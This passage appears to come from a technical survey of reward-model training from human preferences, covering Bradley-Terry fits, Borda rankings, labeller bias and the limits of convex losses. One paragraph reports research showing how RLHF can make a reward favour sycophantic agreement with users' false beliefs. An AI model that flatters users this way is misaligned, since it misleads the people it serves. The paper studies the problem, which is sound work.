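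Dong and colleagues ran experiments on one synthetic and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which they turned into preferences by comparing ratings. Sushi contains users' rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of answers in multi-turn conversations. For the real data, they computed features with pretrained sentence encoders, using MiniLM on all three datasets and MPNet as a second encoder on Jester and Sushi. At each feature dimension, they grouped the items with identical features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

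The paper reports its results as curves, without tables of values. In every panel, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the dimension increases. The paper says the total is "often" lowest at an intermediate dimension on the synthetic data, Jester and Sushi, but only that it may be on MT-Bench.

The falling and rising curves fit the theory, but the intermediate minimum needs another explanation wherever the features are nested, as they are by construction in the synthetic data. If the total rises for an explicitly fitted reward, either gradient descent stopped short of the best scores or the estimates are noisy. For the DPO curves, the researchers held one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so the total could move in either direction. Those curves do not show what DPO would learn if it were retrained with each set of features.

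So the experiments give little reason to prefer a smaller reward model when data are plentiful. With few comparisons, a smaller model may still do better, but that would be because the larger one overfits in the ordinary way. Dong and colleagues have better support for their warning that extra features stop helping past some point, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement that no score can represent.

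### Labels that differ from the preference of interest

Skewed labels can do harm even if some reward in the class fits them perfectly. The ranking error measures agreement with the labellers, so the earlier split into finite data, surrogate mismatch and a limited class does not cover this failure. A systematic skew can reverse the majority preference on a pair, whereas random label flips at a rate below one half cannot.

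Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people favour longer responses. It includes an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer responses reproduces 57.1% of human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. Guessing would reproduce 50%, so length is far from a full explanation of the labels, but the rule applied to over 96% of the pairs in each dataset. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete.

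In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study responses that endorse a false belief stated or implied in the prompt. They derive a condition on labellers' bias under which the learned reward favours agreement over correction. In that case the reward model has learned the labels accurately, and the error comes from the labellers' bias.

Xing offers a model of how such skews arise. Let Δ be the difference in quality that a labeller would see after careful study. The log-odds of the label are then

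b + mΔ,

where m ≥ 0 measures how much attention the comparison gets and b is a default, such as a taste for a familiar format. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information once it costs more than it is worth. In that theory m is the inverse of the cost of information, so m is small when a difference is expensive to check.

A close vote therefore has two possible explanations. With no default and full attention (m = 1), a quality difference of 0.2 gives a 55–45 split. A difference of 2 gives the same split if attention is only 0.1. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The logistic loss assigns the same small score difference to both. This could be a serious mistake when a response is fluent but subtly misleading.

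If attention is the same on every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are the true rewards multiplied by a constant, so the order stays the same. Uneven attention can change the order. Xing's example in the table above comes from true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with attention of 0.4 on the pair (A, B), 0.2 on (A, C) and 2 on (B, C). Labellers choose the better response more often than not on every pair, but the differences in attention create curl, and the logistic fit ranks B above A.

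Defaults can make a reward model rank responses wrongly without creating any curl. Suppose attention is uniform and each response has its own bonus for format, so b is the difference between the two bonuses. The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with quality and format added together in the score. If A is better by 1 but B's format is worth 1.5 more, 62% of labellers choose B. A sufficiently flexible reward model reaches the lowest possible logistic loss and ranking error on these labels, but still ranks B, the worse response, above A.

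More labels of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. Xing proves that for any candidate reward, some choice of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Even if attention is known and there are no defaults, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/(mΔ)² when mΔ is small. If attention falls to a tenth, the same task therefore takes about a hundred times as many labels.

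Data on how people reach their choices, such as response times, may help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference on every trial. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and the average fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, though, and a labeller who overlooks a hidden flaw may answer quickly and confidently.

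## What a single score learns when preferences are not Bradley-Terry

Suppose a reward model has unlimited capacity, so its only restriction is that it gives each response a single score. With unlimited data, the scores that minimize a surrogate loss then depend only on what labellers prefer and which pairs they compare.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Let p_ij be the probability that a labeller prefers response i to response j, and let w_ij be the share of all comparisons that set i against j. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected logistic loss equals a constant plus

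Σ w_ij KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the labellers' preferences, and each pair counts in proportion to how often labellers compare it. Statisticians call this a KL projection. If the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the projection reproduces them on every pair that labellers compare. Otherwise some misfit remains however many labels the developer collects.

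Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They started from known scores and altered the preference probabilities so that no scores fitted them exactly but the original scores remained the closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error of the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the unaltered preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8.

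The previous section noted that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources. Formally, the probability of a labelled triple must factor as

P(x, y⁺, y⁻) = P(x) p₊(y⁺ | x) p₋(y⁻ | x).

Conversely, any Bradley-Terry preferences could have come from a dataset of this kind. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using the criterion as a warning sign. If a developer writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are strongly dependent, and the Bradley-Terry model may well be wrong.

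Dependence between the winner and the loser doesn't prove misspecification, though. Suppose labellers compare each pair of the earlier three responses, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, equally often. The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the winner and loser are still dependent because labellers never compare a response with itself, so knowing the winner rules out one possible loser.

Bipartite ranking also assumes independent sources. Every item is either good or bad, and the aim is to maximize AUC. *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* (Uematsu and Lee, 2017) studies when minimizing a convex loss ranks items by the ratio p₊/p₋, the best order. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* proves that the logistic and exponential losses both do this. For both, the best score difference on a pair is a multiple of the log-odds, and here the log-odds add up across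 pairs, so one score can match them all. The hinge loss can instead tie two items with different ratios, as it tied A with B in the earlier example. (A later section covers some constrained classification problems where it does better.) Raising the hinge loss to a power above one removes the kink and makes it consistent for AUC.

### Ranking by total wins

When the preferences are not Bradley-Terry, the logistic loss still has a simple rule for the order. Its derivative with respect to the score r_i is

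Σ_j w_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij],

which must be zero at the minimum. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

Now suppose labellers compare all pairs equally often, so the weights cancel. For each response i,

Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j).

If we add one half to both sides, as if each response also drew against itself, the sum on the right runs over the same set of responses for every i, and it increases with r_i. A response with a higher total win probability must therefore have a higher score. Voting theorists call this total the Borda count. In an election where everyone ranks all the candidates, a candidate gets one point for each rival below it on each ballot. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the link between these scores and the Borda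 count to a 2009 voting paper by Anderson and colleagues and to work on RLHF by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The Borda order can contradict the majority. If labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, the Borda order ranks B above A, even though labellers prefer A to B more often than not.

| Pair | Labellers preferring the first | Prediction of the logistic fit |
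| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 60% | 43% |
| A and C | 60% | 77% |
| B and C | 99% | 82% |

A's win probabilities sum to 1.20 and B's to 1.39, so the fit puts B first. The resulting order, B, A, C, has a ranking error of 33.7%. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair and has an error of 27%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give that order, so the reward class contains the best ranking, but training on the logistic loss does not find it.

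Xing's example in the previous section works the same way. If 60% of labellers prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, the fit puts B first whenever more than 80% prefer B to C. The mistake can be larger. If 73% prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C, the fit still puts B first. Its ranking error is then 41%, compared with 26% for the majority's order.

Switching to another standard loss doesn't help in the 60–60–99 example. The table gives the scores that minimize each loss, with C fixed at zero.

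| Loss | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Squared | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |

When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the squared loss always gives the Borda order because each score is a linear function of the response's total wins. The exponential loss has a different first-order condition but also puts B first here. The hinge loss ties A with B.

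The Borda order agrees with the majority on every pair if, whenever one response beats another, it also does at least as well as the other against every third response. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. The example lacks it because A beats B, but B does far better than A against C.

The fitted ranking also depends on how often labellers compare each pair. If they compared A with B more than about twice as often as they compared either with C, the logistic fit would put A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Developers set these frequencies, often unintentionally, when they decide which responses to send to labellers.

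### When the Borda order is a reasonable target

Putting B first raises the ranking error, but it isn't obviously a mistake. The percentages in the example could come from three groups of labellers: 59% who rank the responses A > B > C, 1% who rank them A > C > B, and 40% who rank them B > C > A. In that case, 60% rank A first and 40% rank it last, while 99% rank B first or second. If these groups hold different but legitimate values, B looks like a sensible compromise.

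Hollender and Kraiczy raise a similar doubt about following the majority. If two groups of labellers have different rankings, majority rule requires the output to switch completely from one group's ranking to the other's when the first group's share falls from just above one half to just below. They suggest that something between the two might be better in many applications.

The Borda order ranks responses by their probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative. B wins 69.5% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a developer who wants a high win rate against this pool of responses should prefer B.

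The case for B is much weaker if labellers are all trying to judge the same fact and sometimes get it wrong. If each labeller is more likely right than wrong on every pair, then A is better than both B and C, and the 60% figures only reflect how hard the comparisons are. Ranking B first is then an error that comes from treating an easy comparison as evidence of a large difference in quality.

The Borda order also depends on the pool. B's lead comes entirely from comparisons with C, so if a language model trained on this reward stops producing responses like C, the reason for preferring B to A disappears. Duplicates can also change the order. If three copies of B are added to the pool and comparisons between copies count as even, A's total rises to 3.00 while B's is only 2.89, so A ranks first. Hollender and Kraiczy cite work by Procaccia and colleagues in which a reweighted Bradley-Terry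 loss is robust to such copies.

### Limits on every convex loss

For a developer who does want the fewest misranked pairs, no tractable convex loss works in general unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) proved in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* that finding scores with the lowest expected number of misordered pairs is NP-hard. If a convex loss could be minimized quickly and its minimizer always gave the best order, minimizing it would solve that NP-hard problem quickly.

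This argument applies only when there are many items to rank and their majority preferences contain cycles. For nine responses to one prompt, a computer can try all 362,880 orders. But Duchi and colleagues also found failures in cases where the best order is easy to see. The net preference for i over j is the number of labellers who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. In their "low-noise" condition, whenever the net preferences for i over j and for j over k are both positive, the net preference for i over k is at least their sum. This rules out cycles. They proved that even under this condition, a loss that adds up a convex function of the score differences, weighted by the preferences, can still give the wrong order. Requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences doesn't fix the problem.

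Uneven numbers of comparisons can produce such a failure:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first | Net preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 100 | 60 | 20 |

The net preference for A over C is 20, above 2 + 10, so the data meet the low-noise condition and the best order is A, B, C. Yet the logistic loss gives scores of about 0.51 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. C beat A 40 times, which lowers A's score, but never beat B. If labellers compared every pair equally often, the low-noise condition would guarantee that the Borda order agreed with the majority, and the logistic loss would rank all three correctly.

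Duchi and colleagues propose merging many comparisons for the same prompt into something more complete, such as a relevance score for each response, and computing the loss on that instead of on each comparison. Convex consistent losses exist for some ranking measures based on such scores, including NDCG, a standard search-engine measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The procedure is consistent only if the number of judgments in each merged group grows with the dataset. Merging replaces the count of misordered pairs, which is still NP-hard to minimize, with a target that developers can reach by minimizing a convex loss.

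Cheng and Duchi (2026) show the value of merging more clearly in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. They consider a score in which a win over j counts as a share of all j's losses, so beating a response that rarely loses is worth more. In the 60–60–99 example, A scores 1.36, B 1.12 and C 0.52, so A comes first. These scores are easy to compute from known win probabilities, but for three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent for this ranking. The procedure is consistent if a developer collects at least as many comparisons per prompt as there are items, merges them into win frequencies and fits the scores to those frequencies with the squared loss.

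Another option is to learn more than one score per response. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) proves that a convex loss consistent for pairwise disagreement over r items needs a number of learned functions that grows at least as fast as r². A reward model has only r outputs, while a model that reads two responses together has about r², one for each pair.

Similar limits apply to measures that focus on the top of a ranking. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012) proves that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for Average Precision or Expected Reciprocal Rank, two measures that search engines use. Expected Reciprocal Rank models a user who reads down a list and stops at the first satisfactory result.

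*On Ranking via Sorting by Estimated Expected Utility* (Usunier and Calauzènes, 2020) later showed that if any convex surrogate loss is consistent for a ranking measure, then so is regression, which estimates the expected usefulness of each item and sorts by it. If regression isn't consistent, no convex surrogate is, and any consistent surrogate must have false minima for some data distributions, where gradient descent can get stuck.

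### When the score must be linear

When each response has its own unconstrained score and every pair is compared equally often, minimizing the logistic loss can rank two responses against a majority preference, but not against a unanimous one. If each labeller has a consistent ranking and all of them put A above B, then A wins at least as often as B against every third response and also beats B directly, so A has more total wins and gets the higher score. Even with equal comparisons, this guarantee no longer holds when the score must be a linear function of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model.

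*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this case using two axioms from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeller prefers one response to another, the reward must be higher for the preferred response. Pairwise majority consistency requires training to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. The paper proves that minimizing any convex loss of the usual kind can violate both axioms, even if each labeller's own ranking comes from a linear function of the same features. The result covers the logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses.

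Four responses with two features each are enough to show how this happens. The first three have the feature values from Ge and colleagues' proof. Two thirds of labellers judge a response by the sum of its features, and the other third prefer a lower first feature.

| Response | Features | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
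| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.012) | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.0007 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but minimizing the logistic loss gives the features weights of about 0.33 and 0.22, which puts C above D. C and D are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and the comparisons involving A and B determine the weights. The two groups disagree about all of those comparisons, which keeps the weights small because large score differences would greatly increase the loss on the minority's votes. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or whose features differ widely.

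Even a mistake of 0.0007 matters because a linear reward makes the same mistake at any scale. A response with features (−10, 12) is clearly better than C for both groups, but its reward is about −0.66.

One remedy is to penalize the model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair, however narrow the majority is. Ge and colleagues show that this satisfies majority consistency. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality, because it can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority. To satisfy both axioms, they propose a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. This requires solving a sequence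 of linear programs instead of running gradient descent. The guarantee also assumes that every labeller's ranking is linear in the features.

More flexible rewards don't restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for one-hidden-layer networks with bounded parameters and any fixed width of at least two. In each proof the number of responses grows with the size of the reward class, and for polynomials of degree d it is d(d + 1) + 2. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed size guarantees Pareto optimality on all datasets, not that a larger model would fail on a given one.

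Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the comparisons. Suppose the differences between the two responses' features all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Then minimizing a convex loss of the usual kind gives a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared, as long as at least two labellers have different preferences. Majority consistency can still fail. A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Evening out the directions may take reweighting or new data, and they leave designing a reweighting scheme to future work.

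In the four-response example, equalizing the lengths is enough to correct the order of C and D. The comparison between them now counts as much as any other, and the feature weights become about −0.23 and 1.89. But B now scores higher than A (1.66 versus 1.43), although two thirds of labellers prefer A. The theorem guarantees neither result, because the directions in this example are far from uniform.

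Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward falls short of satisfying both axioms. They add a separate slack term to each response's score and use a linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops enough preferences to break the cycles, but never a unanimous preference. The total slack indicates how badly the preferences fit the features.

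A new response has no slack, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes the linear part for each majority preference that it does not satisfy by at least a small margin. This penalty is a hinge loss on majority preferences instead of individual votes.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used the rankings from 500 of these groups at a time, with 768 features per statement.

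| Method | Majority preferences reversed, excluding unanimous ones | Unanimous preferences reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear reward, logistic loss | 22.7% | 2.2% |
| Linear reward, slack method with penalty | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The difference is large, but the researchers counted reversals on the same preferences they used for fitting, so it doesn't show which reward would rank new statements better. Fitting with the logistic loss also has a different goal from minimizing reversals, because it is meant to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. The results do show that a linear reward could satisfy nearly all of these majorities and that fitting with the logistic loss produced one that did not.

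Nasipuri and colleagues also show that the conflict between axioms and features can't arise when there are d features and at most d + 1 responses, with no special alignment among the responses, because a linear reward can then produce any ranking. A modern language model has thousands of features, so it could easily fit any ranking of the responses to a single prompt. The conflict comes from using the same weights for every prompt.

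## How convex losses fail on a restricted reward class

Labellers disagreed in most of the previous section's examples. If the reward class is small enough, a convex loss can do much worse even when labellers agree on every pair.

Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of a response, in thousands of words, which it multiplies by a weight w to get the score. In 90% of pairs, labellers prefer a response that is 50 words longer because it answers more fully. In the other 10%, they reject a response with 1,000 extra words of padding. In the model's units, the preferred response is therefore 0.05 longer in 90% of pairs and 1 shorter in the rest. Any positive w ranks 10% of the pairs wrongly, and any negative w ranks 90% wrongly.

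For a surrogate loss φ, the risk and its slope at zero are

R(w) = 0.9 φ(0.05w) + 0.1 φ(−w)

R'(0) = φ'(0) × (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1) = −0.055 φ'(0).

A calibrated convex loss has a negative slope at zero, so R'(0) is positive. Since R is convex, it keeps rising to the right of zero, and its minimum lies at a negative w. Minimizing any calibrated convex loss therefore gives a reward that ranks 90% of the pairs wrongly, although the class contains rewards that rank only 10% wrongly. The minimum is at w = −1.20 for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge, −0.76 for the exponential and −0.54 for the squared loss.

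The bracket in the second formula is the average feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. With a single feature, every calibrated convex loss gives w the sign of this average. The 50-word pairs contribute only 0.045 to it, while the padded pairs contribute −0.1, so a few large violations outweigh many small correct margins. To give the 50-word pairs a score difference of just 1, w would have to be 20. The padded pairs would then have a difference of −20, and the average logistic loss would be 2.28, compared with 0.68 at w = −1.20. (The sigmoid loss, which is bounded, is lowest at large positive w, but a later section explains why gradient descent may not get there.)

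This example adapts one in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). In the original, a fraction ν of the points lie at distance 1 on the wrong side of the best boundary, and the rest lie at distance M on the right side. The slope has the wrong sign whenever (1 − ν)M < ν. However small ν is, a small enough M makes the surrogate minimizer wrong on all but a fraction ν of the points. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues conclude that for linear predictors and any convex loss, even if some predictor has a low error rate, there is no guarantee on the error rate of the one that training selects. Calibration rules this failure out only in special cases, such as when some linear predictor makes no mistakes or when the class contains every function.

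### Random label noise

Random label flips can't cause this failure when there is only one feature. Flipping each label with probability η below one half multiplies the average feature difference by 1 − 2η, which is positive, so the difference shrinks but keeps its sign.

With two features, random label flips are enough to make convex losses fail. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves this with four examples, which work equally well as comparisons. The table gives the feature differences for each comparison (preferred response minus rejected). The last column shows the score differences that minimize the logistic loss when γ = 0.02 and 10% of labels are flipped.

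| Pairs | Feature difference | Fitted score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | (1, 0) | 2.45 |
| Two | (γ, −γ) | −0.14 |
| One | (γ, 5γ) | 0.98 |

A reward equal to the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly, and without noise the logistic loss also leads to a correct ranking. With noise, the fitted weights are about 2.5 and 9.3, and half of the pairs are ranked wrongly. The first feature gives the three pairs with small differences a sizeable score difference only if its weight is large, but a large weight produces a very high loss on each flipped copy of the (1, 0) pair. Training therefore keeps that weight small and relies on the second feature, where the (γ, 5γ) pair outweighs the two (γ, −γ) pairs, so those two are misranked.

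Long and Servedio prove that for any noise rate between 0 and one half, and any smooth, non-increasing convex loss that slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for large margins, some value of γ produces this result. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. The hinge loss doesn't, because it has a kink, but it fails on the same data. Its best weights are 1 and 9.8, which give the (γ, −γ) pairs a score difference of −0.18. Two standard defences against overfitting don't help either. For any fixed number of training rounds, or any fixed limit on the total size of the weights, the error on some datasets is still one half or arbitrarily close to it.

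They also tested boosting algorithms, which add up many simple rules to make a classifier, on synthetic data with yes-or-no features and 10% label noise. Over 100 datasets, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on mistakes. Penalizing large mistakes less heavily helped a little, but even MadaBoost's error was well above the 10% noise rate.

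One convex loss, the "unhinged" loss 1 − u, does withstand random flips. It is linear and can be negative. If the length of the weight vector is limited, the best weights are proportional to the average feature difference, so noise doesn't change their direction. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that this loss can rank half of the examples wrongly even when the labels are clean and a linear predictor could rank every example correctly. Half of the paper's examples have small feature differences, and the large differences in the other half determine the average. Thus, in any number of dimensions, the unhinged loss has the weakness shown in the length example.

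### What a margin restores

In the random-noise theorem, the margin γ depends on the noise rate and may have to be very small. Useful guarantees become possible if γ is fixed first.

Suppose the features are scaled so that the difference between two responses' feature vectors has length at most 1. Suppose also that some weight vector of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the pairs a score difference of at least 1 in the right direction. Its score differences all lie between −B and B, so B limits how far the worst violation can exceed the smallest correct margin. In the length example, w = 20 gives B = 20 and ν = 10%.

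Ben-David and colleagues show that minimizing the hinge loss then gives a ranking error of at most

(B + 1)ν.

Under the good weight vector, the hinge loss is zero on pairs with a score difference of at least 1 and at most B + 1 on the others, so it averages at most (B + 1)ν. The minimizer's average hinge loss is no higher, and its ranking error is at most that loss, so (B + 1)ν also bounds the ranking error. For B = 10 and ν = 1%, the bound is 11%. For the length example it is 210%, which doesn't limit the error.

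They also prove that no convex loss can guarantee much better. For every convex loss, the worst-case error is at least (B + 1)ν/2 or one half, whichever is smaller. With B = 10 and ν = 1%, this lower bound is 5.5%.

Their proof of this lower bound uses a classifier with a constant term, which a reward model lacks because constants cancel in score differences. A construction from Long and Servedio, in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, avoids the constant term. Here is a version of it for pairs:

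| Share of pairs | Feature difference |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | (0, 1) |
| 9% | (0.1, 0) |
| 1% | (−1, 0) |

Weights of 10 and 1 give every pair except the last 1% a score difference of 1, and the weight vector has length just over 10. But when the first weight is zero, the slope of the risk with respect to that weight is φ'(0) × (0.09 × 0.1 − 0.01), which is positive. Minimizing any calibrated convex loss therefore makes the first weight negative, so 9% of the pairs are ranked wrongly, close to the hinge loss's ceiling of 11%.

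Long and Servedio consider an adversary who can replace a fraction of the training examples. If the margin is γ and the target error is ε, minimizing a convex loss can fail once that fraction reaches 16εγ, even with the usual penalties on large weights. They also give an efficient algorithm that combines random linear rules by voting and boosting instead of minimizing a convex loss. It tolerates more corruption by a factor of order √log(1/γ), which is only about 2 at γ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

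Convex losses differ more in how their worst cases grow with B. Ben-David and colleagues prove lower bounds for several of them, each capped at a constant. For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)², the bound is ν(B − 1)²/128. The worst case for the ordinary squared loss, which IPO uses, also grows quadratically. For the exponential loss, their general inequality gives ν(e^((B−1)/4) − 1)/(2(e² − 1)). The paper prints e^B instead, which doesn't follow from the inequality. For the logistic loss, the bound is about νB/8 when B is large.

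The logistic result is only a lower bound, but the argument for the hinge also yields an upper one. Multiplying the good weights by any positive t shows that the ranking error is at most

[log(1 + e^(−t)) + ν log(1 + e^(tB))] / log 2.

With the best t, this grows roughly as νB log(1/(νB)), so the logistic loss matches the hinge loss up to a logarithmic factor. The table uses B = 1,000 and ν = 0.001%, values at which the losses differ clearly.

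| Loss | Growth with B | Worst-case ranking error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | Linear | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Logistic | Linear, up to a logarithm | 0.5% to 8.1% |
| Squared hinge | Quadratic | At least 7.8% |
| Exponential | Exponential | At least 12.5% |

Finite data don't change this order much when there are many features. With n training examples, the hinge guarantee becomes 2(B + 1)ν plus a term of order B²/n, and the squared loss has an estimation error of the same order.

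The hinge loss does best here, although it did worse than the logistic loss in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, where labellers split on every pair. The margin guarantees instead assume that one reward agrees with nearly every label. Each minority vote counts as a violation, so ν can't be lower than the minimum ranking error, estimated earlier from the InstructGPT agreement rate at roughly 16% to 27%. Even at ν = 16%, the hinge guarantee is worse than guessing once B exceeds about 2.1. Once B exceeds 5.25, there is a version of the length example in which every calibrated convex loss ranks 84% of the pairs wrongly. These theorems therefore offer little reassurance about any loss on typical preference data.

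### Do large reward models fail this way?

The hinge guarantee holds for any reward class whose score differences stay between −B and B, including nonlinear classes such as neural networks. The bad examples, however, depend on a class too small to treat different kinds of pairs differently.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, show that the failure in the random-noise theorem extends to a wider family of losses, including ones that treat the two labels differently, but disappears with a richer class. Their boosting algorithm fails on the four examples when it learns a linear rule. When it learns decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules with the same losses, it finds the best possible predictor at any noise rate below one half. With 10% noise, the ideal score difference under the logistic loss is log 9, or about 2.2, on every pair. A flexible model can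 produce that difference, but a linear reward on those two features can't. Long and Servedio had already noted that their result depends on this restriction, which forces a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones.

A large reward model is far more flexible than a two-feature linear rule. In the length example, a network that detected padding could rank every pair correctly. But a reward model with only its last layer trained is still linear in fixed features, and even a network with every layer trained can't fit each comparison independently.

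As earlier examples showed, a convex loss can also fail when the class contains the best ranking. Cheng and Duchi prove that for linear predictors and any convex loss of the usual kind, there are data that some weight vector classifies as well as any function could, but the weight vector that minimizes the surrogate loss is almost at right angles to it. They propose collecting several labels per example and training on the majority vote. As the number of labels per example grows, the minimizer's error converges to the lowest possible if the class contains a perfect predictor of the majority label and any predictor in the class can be scaled up.

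In the four-pair example, taking the majority of three labels cuts the noise from 10% to 2.8%, but minimizing the logistic loss still ranks two pairs wrongly. Taking the majority of five cuts the noise to 0.9%, and minimizing the loss then ranks all four correctly. Voting doesn't help in the length example, because labellers already agree and no weight ranks every pair correctly.

The worst cases also need unusual data, with all the pairs concentrated on two or three feature differences. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) gives conditions under which the hinge loss is much safer. Suppose there are d features, each class is spread about equally in all directions without heavy tails, and a linear rule separates the classes with a margin of at least a constant times 1/√d. Then an adversary can flip a constant fraction of the labels with almost no effect on accuracy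 on clean data, because the flipped examples point in many different directions and their effects on the weights largely cancel.

Preference data may well break these conditions. Language-model features may not be evenly spread, and violations with a common cause, such as padding, could all pull the fit in the same direction. If the adversary can also choose the features of the corrupted examples, the fraction of corrupted examples that Talwar's analysis allows falls to the order of the margin, in line with the earlier theorems.

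Experiments with large reward models show only small differences between the standard losses. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses. They tested each resulting model on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

| Loss | Average RewardBench score |
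| --- | --- |
| Logistic | 93.8 |
| Hinge | 93.3 |
| Squared, with a target margin | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy on each response separately | 87.6 |

The other four, all variants of the logistic loss, scored between 92.9 and 93.7. The only large drop came from the cross-entropy loss, which is applied to each response separately instead of to the score difference. The squared loss did slightly worse than the hinge and logistic losses, which is consistent with the worst-case theory, but the gap was far smaller than the theory allows.

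This is good evidence that the choice among standard pairwise losses matters little on carefully filtered data, but much weaker evidence that convex losses find the best available ranking, because they can all fail together. In the length example, all four standard losses rank the same 90% of pairs wrongly, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The filtering may also have removed the most damaging pairs. Liu and colleagues kept adversarial pairs from one safety dataset only if an earlier version of their model already ranked them correctly. Some training prompts also overlapped with the benchmark, although removing about 5,000 of them raised the logistic score to 94.3.

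Nasipuri and colleagues fit a linear reward to human preferences with the logistic loss and found that another linear reward on the same features satisfied most of the majority preferences that the fitted one reversed. A similar test for a neural reward model would start from the trained weights and search for weights in the same network that rank more of the pairs correctly.

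## When a convex loss stays consistent without realizability

The convex losses in the last section failed because the score differences on different pairs could not vary independently. Some milder restrictions limit which decisions a model may make but leave the sizes of its scores free. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2026) shows that minimizing the hinge loss under such a restriction finds the best decision rule in the class, even if the class excludes the best rule overall. The logistic, squared and exponential losses do not have this guarantee.

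### Restricting only the decisions

The paper illustrates this with a three-input example, adapted here with round numbers. A lender sorts applicants into three bands by credit score and wants to approve the ones who will repay. A regulation forbids approving one band while rejecting a higher one.

| Band | Share of applicants | Share who repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 70% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% |
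| High | 20% | 70% |

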